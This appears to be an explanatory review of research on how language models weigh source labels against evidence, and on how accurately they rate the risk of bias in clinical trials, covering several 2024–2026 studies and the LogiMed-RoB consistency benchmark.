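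One statement argued for recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state. Deepseek Reasoner gave it 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. The model seems to have rated how well the statement fit its author instead of how good the argument was. If nationality mattered at all, it arguably should have raised the score, since people who depart from their own side's position have less obvious motives for bias.

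The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, recommends asking a model the same question with and without the source. This shows whether the source label changes the answer, but a change isn't necessarily an error. A model that gave Mehr News and the BBC equal credence on Pogba would pass the test but be less accurate than one that weighted them by their track records.

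### When a label is evidence

A source label is evidence if it helps predict whether a claim is true after the reader has considered the claim's content. A model that responds to a label without this predictive value is biased, even if the label is respectable.

Suppose a health agency's claims are true 80% of the time and an online forum's 40% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 for the agency and 2 to 3 for the forum, a sixfold difference, or 7.8 decibans. This difference could come entirely from the evidence behind the claims. Suppose claims from either source are true 90% of the time when they rest on a large trial and 30% of the time otherwise. If five sixths of the agency's claims and one sixth of the forum's rest on large trials, the overall rates are exactly 80% and 40%. A reader who knows whether a claim rests on a large trial then learns nothing more from the source's name, and adding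 7.8 decibans for the agency would count the quality of its trials twice. The name of an agency or a sponsor would deserve some weight if its claims were more often true even when the trials were equally good.

By this standard, the outlet descriptions in CONFACT contained a little evidence, because they made the models more accurate. The models' response to the nationality labels looks like prejudice, since the models were given the whole argument. Schuster and colleagues' results can't be classified either way, because the facts they used were neither true nor false.

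Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to the reliability of real news outlets. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a particular outlet had given a different number and asked again. The 132 outlets had reliability scores that combined several existing ratings. How much a model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

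The models knew more about the outlets than these revisions suggest. When the researchers had them rate each outlet first, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reliability scores. The revisions then followed the models' own ratings moderately well (0.46) but the reliability scores only weakly (0.09). Ashkinaze and colleagues had assigned the numbers to outlets without regard to reliability, so reliable outlets were no more likely to be right within the experiment, and a model that ignored the labels would have lost no accuracy. The models couldn't have known this, so it is still fair to expect them to use the outlets' reputations, but the experiment can't measure how much doing so would have helped.

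Source labels also affect which documents a model chooses in the first place. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. The study compared pairs of results in which the better result met one more of the user's requirements. When the worse result came from a site the agent favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, an agent that selected only one of the two typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse one 2% of the time. Putting a favoured site's name on the same result also made agents more likely to select it.

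Song and colleagues found that these preferences weakened when the agents were given information missing from the search results. The agents may therefore have been using the site's name to guess at what they couldn't see. This is reasonable if the guesses are accurate, but it doesn't justify choosing a result that is visibly worse.

### Authority and evidence in health claims

In medicine, a model should give more weight to a study's quality than to the fame of whoever cites it. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that retrieved documents strongly influenced six models' answers to health questions whether or not the documents were reliable. Documents written to mislead could reduce agreement with the correct answer to nearly zero, although adding a single helpful document improved it substantially.

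In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied the authority of the source and the strength of the evidence separately. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each model then saw a claim contradicting its view, along with a source and a study, and rated the original claim again. The four sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). The four studies ranged from a pilot with 24 people and no control group to a randomised trial of 8,200 people, which three laboratories had replicated.

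Qi and Lerman summarise the results with a measure they call Trust Elasticity:

Trust Elasticity = shift toward the contrary claim / (authority level × evidence level)

The measure divides a model's shift by the product of the authority and evidence levels, each of which runs from 1 to 4, so it can't show whether authority or evidence matters more. A model that shifted by two points whatever the source or study would score 2.0 for the Reddit user's pilot and 0.125 for the WHO's trial, and would appear to trust the weakest evidence most. One row of Grok-3's results reads 2.00, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.50 as the evidence improves, which is the same two-point shift divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4.

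Their Authority Substitution Rate is more useful. It uses only the two weakest kinds of study and measures how often a source from the top two levels produced a larger shift than one from the bottom two. Averaged over the 12 claims, the rate was 75% for GPT-4o, 46% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40% for Grok-3 and 34% for Llama 3.3 70B. Ties count as failures, so a model whose answers varied at random would score somewhat below 50%. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, clearly responded to authority when the evidence was weak.

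Qi and Lerman don't report the matching figure for evidence, which is how often a better study produced a larger shift when the source stayed the same, so their results can't show whether source or evidence quality moves models more. The raw shifts for the 16 combinations could, at least for a change from Reddit to the WHO compared with a change from a small pilot to a replicated trial. Kesselheim's experiment with internists allowed a similar comparison, and rigour had the larger effect.

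Even GPT-4o's response to authority isn't clearly a mistake. The prompt described the WHO's claim as an official policy statement, which would normally rest on more than a 24-person pilot, so the WHO's name may be evidence of research that the prompt didn't mention. To rule this out, an experimenter could tell the model that the WHO and the Reddit user were citing the same pilot and that no other research existed.

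## How accurately do models rate the risk of bias in a study?

A model can give more weight to better studies only if it can identify them. Researchers test this by asking models to rate clinical trials with the tools that human reviewers use, then comparing the models' ratings with the reviewers'. Most tests with RoB 2, the standard tool for randomised trials, have found agreement not far above chance. Human reviewers also often disagree with one another, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the model was wrong.

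### How RoB 2 works

RoB 2 rates a single result, not a whole trial, because a trial's data may be reliable for deaths but poor for pain. It divides the possible sources of bias into five domains: the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. These domains contain 22 signalling questions (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025, *ROBOTO2*), which reviewers answer with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". For each domain, a flowchart turns the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewers can overrule.

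Take the flu trial in which the patients knew what they were taking, and suppose they recorded in a diary when they felt well again. A reviewer would work through the domain on measuring the outcome roughly like this:

1. Was the method of measurement unsuitable? No, a symptom diary is a reasonable way to time a recovery.
2. Could the measurement have differed between the groups? Probably not, since both groups kept the same diary.
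3. Did the person assessing the outcome know which treatment the patient had received? Yes, because with a diary the patient is the assessor.
4. Could that knowledge have influenced the assessment? Yes, a patient who expects the new drug to work may report feeling well sooner.
5. Is it likely that it did?

Answering "probably yes" to the last question leads to a rating of high risk, and "probably no" leads to a rating of some concerns. The reviewer can't tell from the trial report which answer is right, so they have to judge how much a patient's hopes could affect a diary entry. If a laboratory machine had measured the virus in nasal swabs instead, the answer to the fourth question would be "no" and the domain would be at low risk.

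A study's overall risk of bias is low only if all five domains are rated low, and high if any domain is rated high. Other combinations usually get "some concerns", though reviewers can choose high risk when several domains raise concerns. The flu trial also has problems with missing data, because a quarter of its patients dropped out, and with selection of the reported result, because the investigators chose their main measure after seeing the data. The manufacturer's funding doesn't count in any domain.

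Reviewers use a different tool, ROBINS-I, when patients were not randomly assigned to treatment. Suppose researchers compare flu patients whose doctors prescribed a drug with those whose doctors didn't. If the doctors mostly prescribed it to younger people, who recover sooner anyway, the drug will look better than it is. This is confounding, the first of seven ROBINS-I domains. *Use of large language models for providing automated feedback*, a review that applied the tool, lists the others as participant selection, classification of the intervention, deviations from the intended intervention, missing data, outcome measurement and selective reporting. Reviewers judge how far a study falls short of the randomised trial it is meant to imitate, and rate its risk of bias as low, moderate, serious or critical. They need to know the subject well enough to say which differences between patients could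 matter, including any that the paper leaves out.

### Measuring agreement

Two raters who mostly give the same answer will often agree by luck. Suppose a model and an expert rate 100 trials, each calls 80 of them low risk, and they agree on 80. If both had handed out their ratings at random, they would both have said "low risk" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the trials and both said something else for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance alone therefore gives 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

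κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, researchers call a κ of up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate and up to 0.80 substantial. The 80% agreement makes the model look better than it is, because the model flagged only 10 of the 20 trials that the expert flagged, along with 10 that the expert had passed.

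Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched reviewers' ratings for selective reporting 80% of the time, with a κ close to zero. The reviewers had rated 89 of the 100 trials low risk. Li and colleagues argue that raw accuracy is a better guide than κ when nearly every trial has the same rating. But a program that always answered "low risk" would have scored 89%, so the 80% is no evidence that the model could tell the trials apart.

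Many studies use a weighted κ, which gives partial credit when one rating is "low risk" and the other is "some concerns". Some also report Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and is often higher when one rating dominates. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a κ of 0.23 and an AC2 of 0.33 for the same overall ratings. Scores from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

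### How well human reviewers agree

Studies of models treat human ratings as the right answers, but those ratings are unreliable. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, describe two experiments by Minozzi and colleagues. When four people applied RoB 2 to 70 trials on unrelated topics, the agreement between their overall ratings (κ) was 0.16. In the second experiment, the trials were on a similar topic, and κ rose from −0.15 to 0.42 after the raters wrote guidance on applying the tool to that topic.

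Agreement on the older Cochrane tool, which RoB 2 replaced in 2019, varied just as widely. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* found an overall κ of 0.02 for physical therapy trials, but 0.62 for whether the investigators had generated a properly random sequence. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared the ratings that different reviews had given the same trials, and found a κ of 0.82 for allocation concealment (whether the people enrolling patients could have foreseen who would get which treatment) and −0.04 for the blinding of participants and staff. Reviewers seem to agree much more when they only have to check whether a paper describes a procedure than when they have to decide whether a flaw matters, as when physiotherapy patients inevitably know which treatment they are getting.

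Published ratings also contain mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues print every rating for their 50 trials. For two trials, the original reviewers rated the overall risk as low despite rating one domain worse, which the rules don't allow. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, found a typing error in a Cochrane review's ratings of one trial. Correcting it lowered the model's score for one domain in one of its two runs, because the model's rating had happened to match the error.

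A model can agree with human reviewers more than they agree with each other, although low agreement between them still limits its score. Suppose two reviewers rate trials as low risk or not, make errors independently and at the same rate, and each rate the correct proportion of trials as low risk. The κ between a perfect rater and either reviewer would then be the square root of the κ between the two reviewers. If the reviewers' κ is 0.16, the perfect rater would reach 0.40 with each of them, and if it is 0.42, 0.65. A model that agrees with the reviewers only as much as they agree with each other makes about as many errors as they do.

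### Results on the older Cochrane tool

Automated risk-of-bias rating existed before chatbots. RobotReviewer, a 2016 system that Hevia and colleagues describe as a forerunner of their own, was trained on trials that people had already rated. It assigned its ratings under the older Cochrane tool.

The first widely cited test of chatbots, *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), compared ChatGPT and Claude, as they were between August and October 2023, with three experts on 30 trials. ChatGPT gave the correct rating 84.5% of the time and Claude 89.5%. However, the study used a modified version of the older tool, and the F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms, were below 0.50 for missing data, selective reporting and other concerns. The study's κ values, which were above 0.80 for most domains, measure whether a model gave the same rating twice, not whether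 it agreed with the experts. Later papers have nonetheless compared them with their own much lower values.

Li and colleagues tested newer models on 100 trials from ten meta-analyses, again with the older tool. They used GEPA, an algorithm that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that do best on a small set of rated examples. With GPT-5 Nano rating the trials and GPT-5 mini helping to improve the prompts, agreement with the reviewers (κ) was 0.60 for random sequence generation, 0.39 for blinding of participants, 0.30 for allocation concealment, 0.19 for blinding of outcome assessors, 0.11 for incomplete data and −0.04 for selective reporting. Even with a simpler tool and tuned prompts, the models came close to the reviewers' ratings in only one domain.

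With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GEPA's prompts had a median accuracy of 0.59 across the domains, compared with 0.38 to 0.49 for three prompts that people had written for earlier studies. The comparison was not quite fair, because two of the older prompts asked for answers such as "probably yes", which Li and colleagues counted as "unclear", and the other was written for RoB 2. All three older prompts did better than GEPA's in the incomplete-data domain.

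### Results on RoB 2

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues ran one of the first large tests on RoB 2. In February 2024 they gave Claude 2 the full text of 100 trials, with a summary of the protocol or registry entry where one existed, and compared its ratings with those in Cochrane reviews. The overall ratings matched for 41 of the 100 trials. Repeating the test in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

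Gandhi and colleagues' test is especially informative because it includes two sets of human ratings. They took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses and had a panel rate the trials without seeing the original reviewers' published ratings. In April and May 2025 they gave the same trials to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It agreed less with either the panel or the original reviewers than those two groups did with each other, though with 50 trials the intervals overlap. It rated 17 trials high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the original reviewers. Its 17 included only 5 of the panel's 11, whereas a stricter standard alone should have captured most of them. o3 was 1.5 times as likely to rate a trial high risk if the panel had done so, which makes its high-risk rating only 1.7 decibans of evidence that the panel rated the trial the same way.

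Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 between March and May 2025. On 100 trials, κ for the overall RoB 2 rating ranged from 0.06 to 0.13. The researchers point out that trained people typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20. But by the square-root rule, a perfect rater would score about 0.4 against such reviewers, so unreliable human ratings explain only part of the result. The models were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings, with a κ between 0.34 and 0.52 when a second researcher repeated the assessments.

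The clear exception is *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), which reports a κ of 0.78 for GPT-5. The table compares the results for the overall rating. The κ values are weighted, except those from Nyrhi and colleagues.

| Raters compared | Study | Trials | Exact agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 and Cochrane reviewers | Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | 100 | 41% | 0.22 |
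| Claude 3 Opus and Cochrane reviewers | Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | 100 | 45% | 0.19 |
| o3 and published reviewers | Nyrhi and colleagues | 100 | not given | 0.06 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 and published reviewers | Nyrhi and colleagues | 100 | not given | 0.13 |
| o3 and published reviewers | Gandhi and colleagues | 50 | 36% | 0.14 |
| o3 and new panel | Gandhi and colleagues | 50 | 46% | 0.23 |
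| Published reviewers and new panel | Gandhi and colleagues | 50 | 54% | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 and Cochrane reviewers | Liang and colleagues | 97 | 74% | 0.42 |
| o3-mini and Cochrane reviewers | Liang and colleagues | 97 | 77% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 and Cochrane reviewers | Liang and colleagues | 97 | 91% | 0.78 |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in the table, so the improvement could be real. But GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of the three models Liang and colleagues tested, also scored much higher than o3 did elsewhere. Its κ values in the five domains were at most 0.07 below GPT-5's. All 97 trials came from one Cochrane review, on preventing mental disorders with the help of community health workers, so the trials were similar and the ratings reflect one team's standards. That probably made the test easier. Until someone repeats the test on trials from many reviews, GPT-5's score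 is weak evidence that current models can rate trials in general.

### High accuracy that a constant answer would match

Two studies report accuracy of 65% or more on RoB 2, well above most of the table, but in one of them, giving every trial in a group the same rating would have scored higher. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues used six trials to develop a prompt and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 others. RoB 2 has two versions of its domain on deviations from treatment, one for judging the effect of assigning patients to a treatment and one for judging the effect of patients sticking to it. For the 20 trials in the assignment group, Claude matched the researchers' overall ratings 65% of the time. The researchers had rated 15 of these trials as raising some concerns, so giving that rating every time would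 have scored 75%. Claude matched them on 70% of the 20 trials in the other group, all of which they had rated high risk, so a constant answer would have scored 100%.

Lai and colleagues tested o3-mini-high, another OpenAI reasoning model, on 29 trials from Cochrane reviews. They used only two ratings, low risk and not low risk, and the model's accuracy averaged 74.5% across the domains. According to their counts, always answering "low risk" would have been right 79% of the time. The model still had some ability to pick out problem trials, since the same counts, pooled across domains and runs, give a κ of about 0.33, which is fair agreement on the usual scale and close to the κ of 0.375 in the worked example.

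Huang and colleagues also found that Claude answered the signalling questions correctly 83% of the time on average, but didn't always follow the flowcharts when turning its answers into a rating. When the researchers applied the flowcharts to those answers, accuracy on the overall rating rose from 70% to 90% for the trials about sticking to treatment. For the assignment trials, the gain was small at best. Ordinary software can apply the flowcharts, as it does in ROBOTO2, but it can't correct a model's wrong answers to the questions.

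### Why the scores differ so much

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tool. Nyrhi and colleagues tested the same four models on another 100 trials with the older tool and found κ values of 0.27 to 0.39, well above the models' values for RoB 2. However, the values for the older tool measure agreement on separate domains, while those for RoB 2 measure agreement on overall ratings, which are harder to match because an error in any domain can change them. If a model matched the reviewers in each domain 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would match them in all five domains for 33% of trials.

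Clearer questions also help. van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, tested GPT-5-mini and four open-weight models with a checklist for how well studies report a certain statistical method. Average accuracy on individual items was as low as about 10%. Agreement with the experts rose after the researchers split two-part questions, removed conditional follow-up questions, and replaced vague terms with things a reader could look for. RoB 2 relies heavily on conditional questions and on words like "likely", so it may be especially difficult for a model. But simplifying it could remove the judgements that make it useful.

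Lenient scoring can make a model look better without any change in its answers. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) tested four models in May 2025 on ROBUST-RCT, a newer and simpler tool with six core items. Agreement with the human consensus (AC2) ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, while the three human raters had a κ of 0.49 with one another. The test covered only nine trials, or 54 judgements. The scoring gave about 83% credit for an answer one step away on the four-step scale, so a model that was one step off on every judgement would have had about 83% weighted agreement. The four models had 80% to 87%.

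Models also do better when they can read more of the paper. Hevia and colleagues had experts answer the signalling questions for 245 trials in children and compared four models' answers with theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.60 out of 1 when it received only the passage that a search ranked most relevant to each question, 0.67 with five passages and 0.71 with the whole paper. A tool that rated trials from their abstracts would have even less information. Even the full text can lack information that human reviewers saw. Li and colleagues converted papers to plain text, which removed the flow diagrams where trials usually show how many patients dropped out. This may be one reason the models did badly on incomplete data.

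To judge whether investigators reported results selectively, a reviewer compares the paper with the protocol or registry entry they filed beforehand. The models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested failed to retrieve public protocols, even after correctly identifying the trials' registration numbers. Wherever a model had marked a trial down for a missing protocol, the researchers replaced its selective-reporting rating with the experts', and κ for that domain rose to about 0.95. They take this to show that the missing protocols caused the low agreement, but the calculation is partly circular because the substituted ratings necessarily match the experts'. The substitution also barely changed o3's overall score. In Eisele-Metzger and colleagues' test, Claude 2 did about equally well with or without a protocol or registry entry.

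A model could also have seen the right answers in training, because Cochrane publishes its reviewers' ratings. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried to prevent recall by explaining the method in detail without naming RoB 2. A much shorter prompt, which they thought made recall more likely, raised exact agreement from 41% to 47% but lowered κ from 0.22 to 0.19, so there was no clear sign of recall. Recall is a greater concern for GPT-5, which came out two years after the review that supplied all of Liang and colleagues' trials. But it can't easily explain all of GPT-5's accuracy, which fell when the researchers reduced the model's reasoning. Testing a model on trials that reviewers rated after its training ended would settle whether recall plays a part.

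### The hardest domains

The hardest domain to rate varies between studies. The table gives weighted κ values by domain from the two studies that report them in the same form.

| Domain | Published reviewers and new panel | o3 and new panel | GPT-5 and Cochrane reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Deviations from treatment | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
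| Measurement of the outcome | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The first two columns come from Gandhi and colleagues and the last from Liang and colleagues. Randomisation has the highest agreement in all three columns, as it did in Li and colleagues' test on the older tool. Papers often state how the investigators generated the random sequence, so a model can find the answer in the text. Lai and colleagues, however, found their lowest accuracy, 62%, in this domain. The model had mostly flagged trials that the Cochrane reviewers had passed.

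Measurement of the outcome is hard to rate because reviewers follow different conventions. Huang and colleagues found that their panel and the Cochrane reviewers disagreed about trials like the flu trial, in which patients who knew their treatment reported their own symptoms. Some Cochrane reviewers answered "no" to the question about influence because the staff who collected the reports didn't know the treatment, while the panel answered "yes" because the patients knew it. A model has to match whichever convention the reviewers followed, but it can't infer that from the trial report.

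Human reviewers also have trouble rating selective reporting. *Effect of standardized training* cites earlier research on the older risk-of-bias tool in which agreement between reviewers (κ) was 0.13 for this domain, compared with 0.74 for sequence generation. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) notes a similar spread for RoB 2, with κ from 0.04 to 0.45 depending on the domain.

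### Too lenient or too strict?

Claude 2's ratings tended to be lenient. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues found 18 domain ratings where Claude and the Cochrane reviewers were at opposite ends of the scale. In 16 of them, Claude's rating was "low risk" and the reviewers' was "high risk". After reading the trial reports, the researchers agreed with the reviewers in 6 of the 18 cases and would have chosen "some concerns" in the other 12. In less extreme disagreements, Claude often treated the allocation as concealed or the outcome assessors as blinded when the reviewers found no assurance of this.

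Later tests mostly found the opposite. In Lai and colleagues' test, o3-mini-high got 74 domain ratings wrong, and in 48 of them it flagged a problem where the Cochrane reviewers saw none. Nyrhi and colleagues found that the models shifted toward "some concerns" and "high risk". On its own, ROBOTO2's pipeline, which then ran on GPT-3.5, rated 101 of 276 trials high risk, while the people who checked and corrected its answers rated 47 high risk. Hevia and colleagues found that even the strongest models chose "no information" too often.

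Much of this strictness comes from reading the text literally. In one trial from Li and colleagues' set, the investigators registered women "by using pre-labelled envelopes to avoid selection bias". The reviewers rated allocation concealment low risk, but the model answered "unclear" because the paper didn't say whether the envelopes were opaque, sealed or numbered. Li and colleagues agreed with the model. Prompts can encourage this habit, as when Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to rely strictly on what the paper reported and not to speculate.

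Human reviewers sometimes speculate about a trial's methods based on its provenance. Huang and colleagues quote a Cochrane review that gave a trial the benefit of the doubt on allocation concealment because it was "conducted by an experienced investigator and clinical trial network". This is reasonable if experienced groups conceal allocation more reliably, but two trials with identical methods sections can then get different ratings. In such cases, a model that follows its instructions exactly will disagree with the reviewers without having made a mistake.

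Other strict ratings are errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes that may cause cancer and found that GPT-5 Nano sometimes misread technical terms about methods and marked papers down as a result. The GPT-5 models were still the closest to the experts overall.

A model that is strict on average can still miss serious flaws. In Nyrhi and colleagues' test, o3 identified 55% of the trials that reviewers had rated high risk, and Gemini Flash 2.0 identified only 5%. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, o3 rated two trials low risk that the panel rated high risk because of missing data. A user who relied on o3 would have discounted several sound trials and trusted these two.

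### Studies without randomisation

Models have done even worse with ROBINS-I. In 2026 Wang, Murad and Rajjo tested Claude, Gemini and GPT on 171 non-randomised studies that two human teams had already rated. They used only domain ratings on which the teams agreed, and they measured a model's accuracy only where it had given the same rating twice. Both choices should have made the test easier, but Gemini matched the humans' overall rating for only 40% of studies and GPT for only 23%. Claude was the most consistent, repeating its own ratings at least 79.5% of the time in every domain, but it matched the humans between 14.4% and 68.5% of the time.

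Here too, results look far better with a simpler tool. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* reports that GPT-4o, Moonshot-v1-128k and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with three experts on 80.8% to 83.3% of ratings for 30 cohort studies, using eight items. Cohort studies are also non-randomised, so the type of study can't explain the whole difference. An earlier test of GPT-4 on ROBINS-I by Hasan and colleagues shows again how much a model's apparent accuracy depends on the measure. Van der Kuil and colleagues cite the test's overall agreement of 61%, while Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite its κ of 0.13.

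Some reviewers already use models for this work because it saves time. In Huang and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 minutes for a person. In the 2026 review *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Microsoft Copilot each drafted RoB 2 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 then reconciled them, and people checked the result. The reviewers didn't measure how often the four systems agreed, but even high agreement wouldn't have shown that the ratings were right, since models can share errors. A correct rating also doesn't show that a model found the right flaw. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) examines this problem by testing whether a model's answers and ratings are logically consistent.

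## Do correct risk-of-bias ratings rest on sound reasoning?

A model can give a trial the right rating for a bad reason. Suppose it rates the unblinded flu trial as high risk only because the manufacturer paid for it. A reviewer would probably choose the same rating, but because of the dropouts, the diaries and the switched outcome. A model that reasons this way would also mark down a rigorous trial funded by industry. Researchers have tested for this problem by checking whether a model's answers follow from one another and from the text, and by changing the text to see whether the answers change too.

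### How LogiMed-RoB checks a model's answers

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, published in September 2026, tested ten models on LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark of 14,820 questions about 860 randomised trials. Most of the questions are RoB 2's 22 signalling questions, asked about 626 results from 201 trials. The other 1,048 concern 659 trials that reviewers had rated with the older Cochrane tool, and for which they had quoted the sentences supporting each rating.

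For the RoB 2 trials, the researchers measured three kinds of consistency:

- **Conditional steps:** Ten of the questions apply only after certain earlier answers. A model passes if it answers such a question when it applies and marks it "not applicable" when it doesn't.
- **Domain ratings:** A model passes if its rating for a domain is the one that the flowchart gives for the model's own answers.
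- **Overall rating:** A model passes if its overall rating equals the worst of its domain ratings.

These are not measures of accuracy. A model that misread every trial but then followed the flowcharts would score 100%.

### Why consistency falls from 99% to 45%

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 98.88% of the conditional steps, the highest rate among the ten models, but only 45.13% of its assessments were consistent from the first question to the overall rating. The researchers call this a "catastrophic Error Compounding Effect", in which small errors on single questions spread through the later steps.

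Ordinary multiplication explains most of the fall. An assessment passes only if all five domain ratings do. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 95.13% of the time for randomisation, 58.48% for deviations from the intended intervention, 87.91% for missing data, 97.47% for measurement of the outcome and 99.10% for selection of the reported result. If failures in different domains are independent, the chance of passing all five is

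0.9513 × 0.5848 × 0.8791 × 0.9747 × 0.9910 = 0.472

Failures on the conditional steps and the overall rating took away only another 1.6 points, leaving the observed figure of 46.75%. The product is also within about five points of the observed figure for each of the other nine models. The table shows five of these models, with all figures as percentages.

| Model | Conditional steps | Deviations domain | All five domains, by multiplication | All five domains, observed | Whole assessment |
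|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9 | 58.5 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9 | 50.2 | 36.4 | 38.9 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 55.3 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3 | 48.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0 | 71.7 | 31.9 | 37.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

This can happen without one error causing another, because the researchers compared each domain rating with the model's own answers, so a wrong answer doesn't by itself make the rating inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low product came mostly from one domain, deviations from the intended intervention. With a perfect score there, its product would have been 81%. People also struggle with this domain. When Huang and colleagues had reviewers judge the effect of assigning patients to a treatment, agreement between the reviewers was 0.27 for deviations, the lowest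 of any domain, compared with 0.87 for missing data.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also leaves out 72 of the 626 assessments, because the researchers excluded responses their software couldn't parse. Counting those as failures would lower the score from 45% to 40%.

### Mismatches that Cochrane's guidance allows

Because reviewers can overrule the flowcharts, a rating that differs from a flowchart's result isn't always a mistake. The official guidance, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), tells reviewers to verify each proposed rating, and the current handbook chapter, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), asks them to justify any change. LogiMed-RoB counts a justified override and a mistake the same way. A fairer test would ask the model to explain each difference and have experts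 judge the explanation.

Good decisions to override the flowchart probably don't explain much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor score in the deviations domain, though. The model's own ratings there matched the published ones 56% of the time, while the ratings the flowchart produced from its answers matched 68% of the time, so on average departing from the flowchart made its ratings worse.

The examples the researchers chose are less convincing than that comparison. There is one for each of the three kinds of inconsistency, all from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cochrane's documents cast doubt on all of them.

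- In the domain example, patients and staff knew who had which treatment, no deviations arose because of the trial, and the analysis was appropriate. The model rated the domain low risk. The researchers say the rules require "some concerns", but the table that Higgins and colleagues provide gives low risk for exactly these answers.
- In the overall example, the model had "some concerns" about four domains and rated the trial high risk. The researchers count this as an error because no single domain was high risk, although RoB 2 allows a high rating when several domains raise concerns.
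- In the conditional example, the model answered "no information" when asked for evidence that missing data hadn't biased the result, then went on to the next question. The researchers say it should have stopped, since the next question applies only after a "no". But the official list of answers in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2) short version (cribsheet)* (2019) has no "no information" option for this question. A reviewer who found no such evidence would answer "no" and continue, as the model did.

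If the scoring software applied the same rule as the domain example, it penalised models for agreeing with Cochrane in the domain where most of them did worst. This can't fully explain their poor results, because the software's ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the published ones more often than the model's own ratings did. The prompts may also have contributed, since they explain how to answer each signalling question but don't include the flowchart for deviations. A model that did badly in this domain may have failed to recall the flowchart rather than reasoned badly.

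The researchers also report that the stronger models often chose the right domain rating even though the flowchart, applied to the models' answers, gave a wrong one. The counts behind this claim conflict with the consistency scores. For randomisation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating differed from the flowchart's in about 27 of 554 assessments, yet the researchers count 142 in which the model was right and the flowchart wrong. Until they resolve this conflict, the benchmark can't show how often models give the right rating when their answers lead to a wrong one.

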